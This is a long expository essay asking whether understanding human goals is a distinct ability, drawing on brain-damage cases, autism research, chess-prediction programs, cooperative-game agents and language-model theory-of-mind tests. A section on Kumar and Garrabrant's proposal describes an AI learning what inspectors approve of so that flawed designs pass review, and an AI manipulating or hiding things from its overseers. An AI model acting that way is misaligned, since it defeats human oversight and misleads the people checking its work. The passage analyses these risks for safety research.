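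The disease also harms abilities that aren't social. Two other tests showed the same pattern, one that involved dividing a quarter of an hour among five jobs at an imaginary hotel and one that involved choosing between risky and safe decks of cards. G.T. could recognise blunders but failed a test much like the hotel task, so the social and non-social abilities may depend on separate systems that the dementia happens to damage together. However, in a conference abstract, *Theory of the mind and frontal lobes*, the neurologist Benito Damasceno mentions several patients with this dementia, or with damage to both frontal lobes, who still pass theory-of-mind tests.

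Cases in which brain damage harms executive function or theory of mind but spares the other seem to be exceptions. *Theory of mind tasks and executive functions* (Aboulafia-Brakha and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 24 studies of groups of patients with brain damage or disease, and found that problems with the two usually occur together. It found few dissociations, but enough to conclude that the two aren't a single ability. *Parkinsonian Patients with Deficits in the Dysexecutive Spectrum are Impaired* (Costa, Peppe and colleagues, 2013) reports a typical example of the association, in which Parkinson's patients with poor executive function did worse on stories about blunders than those with normal executive function.

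This association doesn't settle much, because the two abilities could rely on neighbouring parts of the brain, or the tests themselves might require self-control and a good memory. But the review does weaken the evidence from G.T. It found that the Strange Stories and the simplest false-belief tasks are relatively insensitive to brain damage, and the Strange Stories were one of the tests on which she made no mistakes. Her score on the blunders test, which is better evidence, was towards the lower end of normal.

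Executive function is also a risky stand-in for intelligence. Di Tella, Ardito and colleagues (2020), in *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions*, tested 81 healthy young adults. How well they understood the Strange Stories was not significantly related to any of the four executive tests, but it did correlate with non-verbal reasoning (r = 0.39). A patient like G.T. could lose the ability to plan but keep the reasoning that helps people understand a white lie.

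### Autistic children and Sally's marble

The most famous claim of a dissociation is about autism. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne test to three groups of children, including autistic children, who were about twelve years old on average, and children with Down's syndrome, who were about eleven. These are their actual ages, not their verbal mental ages, which are the ages at which typical children understand language equally well.

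| Group | Children | Average verbal mental age | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | about 4 years 5 months | 23 (85%) |

All the children knew where the marble really was and remembered where Sally had put it. Low intelligence couldn't explain why most of the autistic children failed, since the children with Down's syndrome had lower mental ages and nearly all passed. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith concluded that autistic children have a specific difficulty with theory of mind. This looked like the evidence needed to support reading (b).

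The claim soon grew into a much broader one, that autistic people lack a theory of mind altogether. Baron-Cohen repeatedly wrote that the difficulty was universal among people on the autistic spectrum, but LaCroix points out that one in five of the autistic children had passed the original test.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, argue that almost every part of the broader claim is wrong. Failing false-belief tasks isn't specific to autism, because children who are deaf or blind, or who have a language impairment, often fail them too. Children with Down's syndrome, who had done well in 1985, also often failed in at least one later study. Many autistic people pass, and in some studies a child's vocabulary predicted the result better than whether the child was autistic. Autism is defined partly by difficulty with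 communication, so a test that depends on following and answering spoken questions puts autistic children at a disadvantage regardless of how well they understand minds.

Several of the best-known results have also failed to replicate. In Francesca Happé's first study using the Strange Stories, and in other early studies, autistic people scored about 1.7 standard deviations below others. In more than a dozen later studies, the average gap was about 0.2, and it may have been zero. The tests also don't correlate well with one another. Across 27 samples, the correlation between scores on the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test was only 0.09. Gernsbacher and Yergeau take this as a sign that the tests don't measure any single ability, in which case it makes little sense to say that autistic people lack it.

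A critical blog post, *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, defends the claim by arguing that the Eyes Test and the Strange Stories involve quite different tasks, so nobody should expect their scores to agree closely. Each test could still draw on some social ability that is atypical in autistic people. The post also objects that the evidence of disagreement among simple false-belief tasks comes largely from people who aren't autistic. This is a reasonable defence of the individual tests, but it makes the original claim harder to sustain, because if the tests measure different things, a low score on one doesn't show that someone lacks theory of mind in general.

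Another reply is that autistic people who pass may be working out the answers in words, without others' quick intuitive understanding. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find it odd that people with communication difficulties would be the ones to rely on language. That objection is somewhat hasty, since many autistic people speak fluently. But the reply makes the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind very hard to test. If failing shows that someone lacks a theory of mind and passing shows that they have compensated for lacking one, no score could count against the claim. LaCroix makes a similar complaint about the whole research programme, which he says has survived because researchers changed its tests and definitions whenever the results were awkward.

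To avoid that problem, researchers would need a test that people can't pass by reasoning in words. Some have tried tracking where people look, but those tests have replication problems, as the studies of toddlers showed.

### Goals in the same studies

Early experiments on autism hinted that understanding goals and understanding beliefs might be separate abilities. In 1986, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith asked children to put sets of four pictures in order, a task that requires little language. In one set, a girl takes a boy's ice cream and eats it while he cries. In another, a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower, a boy takes the bear behind her back, and she turns round in surprise. The autistic children did as well as the others on the ice cream story but worse on the teddy bear story.

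Baron-Cohen and colleagues counted only the teddy bear story as a test of understanding mental states. But a child who makes sense of the ice cream story presumably sees that the girl wants the ice cream and the boy doesn't want to give it up. If so, the autistic children understood goals and had trouble only when a character didn't know something. Even that trouble may not have been real, because four teams repeated the experiment and found no difference on the teddy bear story, with an average gap close to zero.

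Gernsbacher and Yergeau list 19 studies in which autistic people understood what others wanted or intended. In one, autistic preschoolers recognised another person's goal and tried to help with it. In another, they looked ahead to where an action was going much as other preschoolers did. Autistic adults judged intentions from videos about as well as non-autistic adults. But the list consists of studies that support their case, and a small study can miss a real difference. A few of the studies aren't really about goals, such as one on whether children understand thought bubbles. Other studies have found difficulties, including Liu's, in which autistic adolescents did worse at inferring intentions from photographs.

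Still, the list makes it very unlikely that autistic people in general can't model goals, as does Crompton and colleagues' finding that autistic people pass information to one another about as well as non-autistic people do. Some autistic people do find particular social situations hard to interpret, and non-autistic people also have trouble interpreting autistic people.

### Can someone with a low IQ understand others well?

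A double dissociation with general intelligence would also require people who reason poorly but understand others well. People with Williams syndrome, which results from missing genes on chromosome 7, once seemed promising candidates. They have an average IQ of about 55, but they are usually very sociable, speak fluently and recognise faces well. Some psychologists proposed that they had an intact "social module".

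The evidence on whether people with Williams syndrome understand minds well is mixed. An early study found that they did better than autistic people on false-belief tasks, but it had no proper control group. A later one found that children with the syndrome did worse than children whose intellectual disability had other causes. *Computerized False Belief Tasks Impact Mentalizing Ability in People with Williams Syndrome* (Hsu and Rao, 2023) used cartoon films to make the stories easier to follow. In a version of the Sally and Anne test, people with Williams syndrome were right about the false belief 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent they would get by guessing. Typically developing children of the same mental age were right 91 per cent of the time. In a task about a container with unexpected contents, the figures were 63 and 100 per cent.

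The participants with Williams syndrome had followed the films. In the Sally and Anne version, they correctly answered 92 per cent of the questions about where the object was and 92 per cent of those about where it had been. They had difficulty with the questions about belief. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if they had an intact social module. Someone can enjoy company and converse well without being especially good at working out what others think.

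*Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children with Cornelia de Lange* (Ellis, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results for two other genetic conditions that often cause intellectual disability. The study included nine children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, nine boys with fragile X syndrome, 22 autistic children and 34 neurotypical children. Nearly all the children with the two syndromes scored at or near zero on spoken false-belief tasks. Most of those with the vocabulary of a typical child of five or older also scored zero, so poor vocabulary wasn't the only reason.

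Ellis and colleagues then used a film that needed no words. A puppet put an object in one of two boxes while a person watched. The person turned away, and the puppet took the object away. When the person turned back, a chime signalled that she was about to reach, and an eye-tracker recorded which box the child looked at. Children who took her belief into account should have looked at the box where she had last seen the object.

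Seven of the nine children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome looked more at the correct box, as did five of the nine with fragile X and 22 of the 34 neurotypical children. Only eight of the 22 autistic children did. The two syndrome groups did significantly better than the autistic group and about as well as the neurotypical one. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the spoken tasks had hidden an ability to understand minds.

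Neither group did significantly better than chance, and seven out of nine and five out of nine could easily come from tossing coins. The neurotypical children didn't do significantly better than chance on the films in which the person saw where the puppet moved the object. These films should have been at least as easy, because the person had a true belief and children only had to expect her to reach for the right box. Ellis and colleagues left them out of the comparison. The looking test is also related to the one that failed to replicate with toddlers. The dissociation would be striking if it held up, and for now the result is a reason to test many more children with these syndromes.

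Before the main films, the children watched simpler ones in which the person reached for an object whose location she knew. All four groups, including the autistic children, looked ahead to where she was about to reach. Some of them may just have been looking at the object, but we would also expect them to look there if they understood what she wanted.

### How much of the double dissociation is left?

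There is a double dissociation between planning and reasoning about other people's thoughts, but the evidence comes mainly from two patients, G.T. and B.M. The patients with dementia don't strengthen it, because they also did badly at dividing their time among the hotel jobs. The dissociation from general intelligence has been shown in only one direction. B.M. had an average IQ but couldn't follow what one person thinks another thinks, and the dementia patients' loss of *g* didn't fully explain their trouble with blunders. But no group with a low IQ has reliably shown a good understanding of beliefs. The children with Down's syndrome in the 1985 study came closest, but later results contradict that finding.

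That missing half may be nearly impossible to find with current tests. Questions about Sally also test memory and language, so a low IQ would lower the score of even someone who understood minds perfectly. The gap therefore isn't strong evidence against reading (b), at least as it applies to beliefs.

None of these studies describes a person who reasons well but can't tell what someone else wants. Even B.M. must have known that Sally wanted her marble, or he couldn't have said where she would look for it. Perhaps goal modelling draws on so many parts of the brain that an injury rarely destroys it without destroying much else, or perhaps it is mostly ordinary reasoning. Researchers may also have missed patients who have lost only this ability, because almost all the studies tested the understanding of beliefs. Patients with damage to the region that Saxe linked to goal-directed action would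 be a good group to test first.

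## Can a system act effectively while modelling people badly?

Machines that reason well but can't tell what others want are common, while people like this are hard to find, so machines are a better test of reading (d), that an agent can act effectively without modelling human goals. Chess programs are a good place to start because people have played billions of recorded games online, so researchers can measure how well a program predicts human moves as well as how well it plays.

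### Strong chess programs predict people poorly

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) sorted games from the chess website Lichess into nine skill levels, from fairly weak players to strong amateurs. They left out the first few moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and any moves that players rushed at the end. This left about half a million positions at each level. In each position, they checked whether a program chose the move that the person had played.

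A chess program can play extremely well and still fail to predict most of the moves people make. Stockfish, then the computer world champion, matched people's moves 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, which learned chess by *self-play* (training only against copies of itself), matched at most 46 per cent. Even these figures include many obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece. By then, the best chess programs had been beating the best human players for about fifteen years.

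Using a chess program to predict people's moves assumes that they always find the best one. Limiting how many moves ahead the program can look, as chess websites do, can make it win about as often as a person does, but it still won't make the same mistakes as a person. The strongest version of Stockfish in the study predicted players at almost every level better than the weakened versions did, and all the versions predicted strong players better than weak ones.

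McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained a separate version for each skill level, using 12 million games per version, to predict the player's next move rather than find the best one. At the skill level it predicted best, each version was right 51 to 53 per cent of the time. Looking ahead, which helps programs play well, made Maia's predictions worse by 5 to 10 percentage points.

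Maia can also predict errors. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group that runs the project, reports that when people make a terrible mistake, such as leaving their queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Maia could not do this if weak players chose good moves and occasionally blundered at random. Their errors follow patterns, which Maia learned from examples.

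There is still a gap between playing chess well and predicting people's moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) tested BT4, a recent Leela network, on a similar set of fast games.

| Program | Games it learned from | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 (2026) | Human games | 57.1% |
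| Maia (2020) | Human games | 51.6% |
| BT4, a recent Leela network | Self-play | 41.3% |

The first two figures come from Monroe and colleagues and the third from Siu and Istead, whose test conditions were slightly different. Siu and Istead put the original Maia at 50.4 per cent, about one point away from Monroe and colleagues' figure, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of nearly 16 points. There is no sign that Leela has become better at predicting people as it has become better at chess.

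Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to predict human moves and to play strong chess. The version trained on human games became Maia-3, which predicts human moves. Training the design on Leela's games against itself added more than 100 rating points to Leela's strength, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a computer chess cup. So a machine needs the right data to predict human moves, but no special mechanism.

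### A known goal and an unknown planner

Chess is an unusually easy case for inferring goals because we already know that the players want to win. The unknown part is the planner, the process that turns that goal into a move. Maia's predictions reflect the biases of players at each skill level.

Maia doesn't need to represent the players' goal of winning, since it would have predicted the same games just as well if they had been trying to lose and consistently failing. It also doesn't represent anything else the players want, such as to relax after work or impress a friend, so it couldn't anticipate that a player might abandon a winning position because their baby had started crying.

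Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined how Maia-2, an earlier version that takes the player's rating into account, predicts weak play. They used positions in which it predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. To test whether Maia-2 predicts these mistakes because it loses track of threats when imitating a beginner, they trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as an attack on a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate whether Maia-2 was imitating a beginner or an expert.

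They then retrained only the network's last layer. After that, Maia-2 chose the best move for the weakest players in 83 per cent of these positions, up from 14 per cent. The earlier layers therefore already contained the information needed for a good move.

Maia-2 can therefore represent a threat while predicting that a beginner will overlook it. A child who passes the Sally-Anne test similarly keeps track of where the marble is while predicting that Sally will look somewhere else. But Maia-2 may have learned only which moves go with a low rating, without representing the beginner as believing anything.

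Skill at chess does help a program predict the moves of very strong players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, gave Stockfish's assessments of the most likely moves to a program built on Maia-3. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. Stockfish helped most when Maia-3's first choice was a blunder that the player avoided. The sample included only about a hundred such players, but the result makes sense, because a program that assumes people play perfectly is less wrong about those who come close to doing so.

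### Why a chess program can afford to be wrong about people

Chess is a two-player *zero-sum* game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game of this kind has a value, $v$, that each side can secure. In other words, there is a strategy $x^*$ for which

$$u(x^*, y) \ge v \quad \text{for every strategy } y$$

Here $u$ is the player's average payoff and $y$ is whatever the opponent does. This is called a *minimax* strategy because it minimises the most the opponent can gain. A player who follows it needs no model of the opponent, and does at least as well against an opponent who makes mistakes as against one who plays perfectly. Chess is too complicated for anyone to calculate the perfect strategy, but strong programs come close enough to beat people.

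A model of the opponent can still be useful. Someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random will break even on average against anybody, but a player who notices that the opponent always chooses rock can win every round. In a two-player zero-sum game, though, players need such a model only to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, not to protect themselves.

In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares a small competitive game with a small cooperative one. In the competitive game, the program makes a move that guarantees it 3 points and earns it 7 if the opponent replies badly. In the cooperative game, it makes a move that will earn 8 points if its partner replies well, but the partner replies badly and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

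Cooperation can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a program learns to pass people in a corridor by practising with a copy of itself. Each walker scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they bump into each other. The table shows what happens when the program then meets a person.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Program keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
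| **Program keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

During practice, the two copies will soon settle on one side. Since left and right are equally good, chance will decide which. If they settle on the left, they will score 1 every time, and more practice will not change anything. But if the people in the building keep right, the program will bump into every one of them.

The program could not have avoided this by analysing the game further, because the rules don't distinguish left from right. It needs information about people, as in reading (c). Without any, the highest average score it can guarantee is one half, which it gets by choosing a side at random.

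Real games have far stranger conventions. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards, so they give each other hints. Carroll and colleagues describe programs that learned, by playing together, to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. No human partner would understand this straight away.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test whether self-play causes this problem in practice. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. They have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

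Some agents learned by self-play, while others finished their training alongside a crude model of a human player. The model copied people's moves from fewer than ten recorded games in each kitchen. It sometimes got stuck, so the researchers added a rule that made it move at random when this happened.

Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. Agents that had trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, but Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games, including many in which people got in the agent's way instead of cooperating. With those games included, the lead over ordinary self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

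The self-play agents' mistakes are more convincing evidence than the scores. In one kitchen with two pots, the agents had learned to use only one, and they stood waiting for its soup while a person started filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they expected everyone to go round in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Like the chess programs, the self-play agents predicted people's moves poorly, but here they lost points because of it. They would have lost more if people hadn't adapted. Players learned to model the agent, predicting where it would walk and keeping out of its path, which raised the team's score and made up for some of the agent's failure to model them.

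Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results, that the successful agents hadn't learned anything about people and had just benefited from a less predictable training partner. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work much better if agents had to practise in many different kitchens.

### Cooperating with people without learning from them

Later work supports the idea that variety matters. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent that cooperated well with people in Overcooked, although its training included no human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes how the method works:

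1. Train several agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save copies of each agent at different stages of its training.
3. Train a new agent to cooperate with all of these copies.

The different starting points produce agents with different habits, and the early copies are clumsy. The new agent therefore can't rely on its partner to be skilful or to follow a particular convention. In the corridor example, half its partners might keep left and half right, so it would do best to watch whether each one keeps left or right and do the same.

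In tests with people, Strouse and colleagues' agent did better than both self-play agents and agents trained with a model of human play. The second result is less surprising given how limited the human models were. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such models with the people they imitated and found that the models didn't cover the full range of human play, for example in how much of the cooking or delivering one player did. Training with varied artificial partners can therefore prepare an agent to work with people better than training with a narrow imitation of a few of them.

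Researchers have since found other ways to add variety. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) presents a method that searches for the partners an agent copes with worst and trains the agent with them. In tests with 40 people in two of the hardest kitchens, it worked better than earlier methods. Also in 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested. Their agents learned by self-play in a huge number of randomly generated kitchens and cooperated with people better than agents trained by several competing methods.

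This work counts against reading (c), at least for simple tasks, because an agent can learn to cooperate with people without data about them or built-in assumptions about how they think. It supports reading (d) less, because an agent that watches which pot its partner is using and then helps fill it has a basic model of what its partner is doing.

It is also unclear how far the method extends. In Overcooked, both cooks want to deliver soup, and each has only six possible actions at any moment. Random variation will probably produce some partners who walk clockwise and others who walk anticlockwise, but it will never produce one who speaks a human language such as Portuguese. The more people's conventions depend on their history, the less an agent can learn about them by practising with random partners.

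### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy involves competition and cooperation. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. An army can support another player's attack, and a player with no allies usually loses. In the version without messages, players can propose alliances only through their moves, for example by supporting a neighbour's army.

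In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA played better than any human. They then used a similar approach for the full seven-player game. The resulting agent did well among copies of itself, but its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games, apparently because it had settled on different conventions. This is good evidence that the kind of game matters, since minimax provides a guarantee in the two-player version but not in the seven-player one.

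In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues added a model of human play. Their new agent, Diplodocus, looks for good moves but has to stay fairly close to what people would do. In simplified form, the probability that it chooses action $a$ is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is how likely people are to choose the action, according to a model trained on human games, $u(a)$ is how well the action is expected to turn out, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the agent keeps to human habits. This is the softmax formula from inverse planning, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, multiplied by $\tau(a)$. An action that people would almost never choose gets very little weight, even if it looks slightly better than the alternatives. Diplodocus uses this approach both to predict the other players and to choose its own moves.

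Two versions of Diplodocus entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. So in a game that requires allies, a fairly simple model of human habits was enough for expert play. But the players' goal was again known in advance, since everyone was trying to control as much of the map as possible.

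### Should researchers build AI that doesn't model people?

Outside games, some researchers have argued that AI systems would be safer if they knew little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) proposed that safety researchers put more effort into AI that works without human models. By human models, they mean models that an AI learns from what people say, do or approve of, and models of human thinking more generally.

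Their main reason is that people need to be able to check an AI's work. In their example, an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what inspectors like, the design may look good only because the AI has learned how to please them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is better evidence of what a student knows if the student studied the subject and not just past papers.

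Suppose that half the AI's designs are good, and that inspectors approve all the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 per cent. If the AI learns what inspectors look for, and 80 per cent of its bad designs now get through, the chance falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 56 per cent, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

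Keeping the AI ignorant of people wouldn't entirely solve this problem. If developers reject every version of the AI whose designs look bad, they may end up with one whose designs only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but think the effect would be weaker, because developers reject designs far less often than the AI adjusts its own plans.

Their other reasons are mostly about what could go wrong if the AI had a fault. If a programmer accidentally reversed a sign, an AI meant to solve puzzles might avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences might do whatever people hate most. An AI that understands psychology would also find it easier to manipulate the people in charge of it or hide things from them. And a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer.

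Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge that models of humans are hard to avoid. Transport systems are for people, so even describing the task of designing one reveals something about them, and puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. An AI that knew nothing about people might prove theorems or build machines atom by atom, but it isn't obvious how anyone would use these abilities to make the world better.

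Critics of the proposal have developed this last point. An AI could do a vast number of things, and people would be happy with very few of them. Each bit of information about what people want rules out half the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits are enough to select one behaviour from about a million. The more of this information an AI can use, the more useful it will be. But an AI that has a lot of it and interprets it correctly already has a good model of people.

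A further difficulty is that supervision can teach an AI about people. This needn't happen if supervisors check only the AI's results. A computer can check a mathematical proof without human involvement, for example. But many safety researchers also want people to comment on how an AI reaches its answers, so that they can catch dangerous reasoning early. Those comments would reveal a lot about how people think and what worries them. An AI for physics might learn most of what it knows about people from them, unlike an AI for marketing, which would already know plenty.

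Defenders of the proposal can reply that it would make an AI easier to monitor. It may be possible to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but it is probably much harder to tell whether an AI thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. If so, a rule against thinking about people at all would be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulating them.

This seems a good argument for keeping specialised systems specialised. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and it would gain nothing from knowing what biologists want. But the argument doesn't extend easily to more capable systems that pursue goals in the world. Such a system might need more computers or raw materials, and would soon find that people control them. That would give it a reason to learn about people, and it might do so quickly. The proposal also comes too late to serve as a general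 policy for AI, since companies already train their most capable systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

### When an agent's plans depend on people

The more general claim behind this debate is that any agent whose plans depend on what people do will be under pressure to model them. A chess program doesn't face this pressure because it can defend against every possible reply. It can do this because the rules determine which replies are possible, there is only one opponent, and that opponent's interests are exactly opposed to the program's.

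Outside games, these conditions rarely hold. Nobody can list everything that people might do in response to a plan, and an agent that prepared for all of it would never get anything done. An agent has to ignore possibilities too unlikely to matter, which requires predicting what people will do. Most dealings with people also involve some cooperation, where a cautious strategy guarantees much less than an agent could achieve by predicting people well.

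The claim therefore seems broadly right, but pressure to model people doesn't always produce a model. An agent may lack the data, or a model may not be useful enough to justify the resources it takes. People may also adapt to the agent instead, as the Overcooked players did when they learned to keep out of its way. Cash machines are effective without modelling anyone because their customers have learned how to use them. This arrangement works as long as people want the machine to succeed, but it would be little use to an agent that people were trying to stop.

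An agent can also predict people without representing what they want. An electricity company can forecast from past records that demand will rise at six in the evening, without considering that people are coming home and want dinner. Its forecasts will be good as long as people's circumstances stay much the same, but the old pattern may not hold if the company doubles the evening price. Some people will run their washing machines later, but few will delay dinner until midnight, and the company can predict this only if it has some idea of what people use the electricity for.

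The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about government policy in 1976. Patterns in people's behaviour can change when a policy changes, because people adjust their plans to the new rules. To predict the effects of a new policy, an economist needs to know what people are trying to achieve. Likewise, the more an agent does things people haven't seen before, the less it can rely on their past behaviour and the more it needs a model of their goals.

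A system needs to understand only the goals that affect its plans. Suppose a delivery robot meets a man with a pile of books in a hallway. To get past him, it only needs to know that he is heading for a cupboard. A robot that tidies up for him also needs to know why he is tidying and what he would settle for. To act for him in situations that neither of them has foreseen, it may need to understand most of his goal system.

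An agent may therefore need to understand someone's whole goal system only if its own goal is to give that person what they want. Other agents can often succeed while understanding much less. A swindler has to know that the victim is lonely and has savings, but not what the victim would have wanted to do with the money.

Even an agent whose developers want it to be helpful may learn only what people approve of when they have limited time and information. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish this from what people would want after careful reflection. If developers train an AI by rewarding it for work they approve of, the training favours an accurate model of their approval. Such an AI could predict people's reactions to its plans very well, and get what it wants from them, while having a poor model of what they would want if they fully understood those plans.

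## Have language models learned to model human goals without evolving to?

Maia learned to predict people from their chess moves, which reveal hardly anything about what the players want outside the game. Language models learn from text, which is a far richer record. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It has no primate ancestors and no human brain with which to simulate other people's. If it can still work out what people want, then a mind can have this skill without primate ancestry, though it may need to learn from what humans have written.

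### False-belief tests and how to break them

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass theory-of-mind tests designed for children. In one type of test, a character finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in these models unintentionally, or the tests don't measure it.

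Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories could make a model fail. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn regardless of the label. A GPT-3-generation model still answered as if she couldn't see inside, so it seemed to have learned how such stories usually go.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) then compared models with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, beat people only at recognising social blunders, as Cuzzolin notes in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (2026).

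Later models handle most of Ullman's changes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used newly written versions so that they couldn't have been in the models' training data. It tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude got 71 per cent of the available marks when it reasoned first and 50 per cent when it didn't.

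All four models scored zero on one type of story, and only GPT-5 scored above zero on another. In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. But if the flower is on top of the suitcase, he will presumably see it as soon as he walks in. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models can't picture the room. Claude's remark also fits Ullman's original complaint that models recognise a familiar story and give the familiar answer. Developers have since released stronger models, which may not fail these stories.

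### Matching people's answers or their methods

Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree about these results partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them in the same way. For example, correct answers might be enough to show that a model can multiply, but they wouldn't show that it has learned the method people use, because it could have memorised a multiplication table.

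They also describe a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its head. Passing wouldn't mean that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for animals. A language model might likewise pass the Sally and Anne test in a way no child would.

Trick questions don't fully solve this problem. Hu and colleagues point out that altered stories may test general reasoning as much as an understanding of minds. Developers can also train a model on each new set of test questions, which raises its scores even if its way of answering hasn't changed.

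Matching people's answers in new and varied situations seems enough to show that a general learner can learn to model human goals, since no practical look-up table would cover all those situations. Nobody can yet specify what using the same method as people would involve, because researchers still disagree about whether people understand each other through theory, simulation or simpler cues.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by testing whether a model uses any consistent theory of minds, human or not. In one setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o predicted which one he would open, given what he likes and what he believes is inside. Its predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that accounted for his desires, his beliefs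 and the effort of walking.

The second setting had the same logical structure, but the character was at a film festival, choosing between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. The films were action, romance or both. If GPT-4o had been applying one theory, its answers in the two settings should have been almost perfectly correlated. The correlation was 0.78 for inferring beliefs, 0.48 for predicting actions and only 0.18 for inferring desires, the part closest to goal modelling.

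Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract or consistent theory of mind. That may be right, but the result for desires is hard to interpret. A man who opens the nearest box reveals little about which fruit he likes, so many of the inferences must have been close to guesses. Waiting another 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than walking across a room, so a sensible person might answer differently in the two settings. The study compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people, and it tested only that model, in November 2024.

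### Acting on what someone believes

Knowing what someone believes is of little use to an agent that can't predict what the person will do next. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a large gap between these two abilities in small open models. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour, a model might be asked whether she knows it is sour, and also whether she will pay for it or complain.

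Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 99.4 per cent of questions about what a character knew, but only 28.9 per cent of questions about what the character would do. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The model must have been making a systematic mistake, probably by predicting that characters would act on facts only the reader knew.

Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its score from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent, so many of its errors came from not using what it had already worked out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar earlier result with GPT-4. In a game where two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers, both can do well by taking turns. GPT-4 could describe this solution when asked but didn't follow it when playing.

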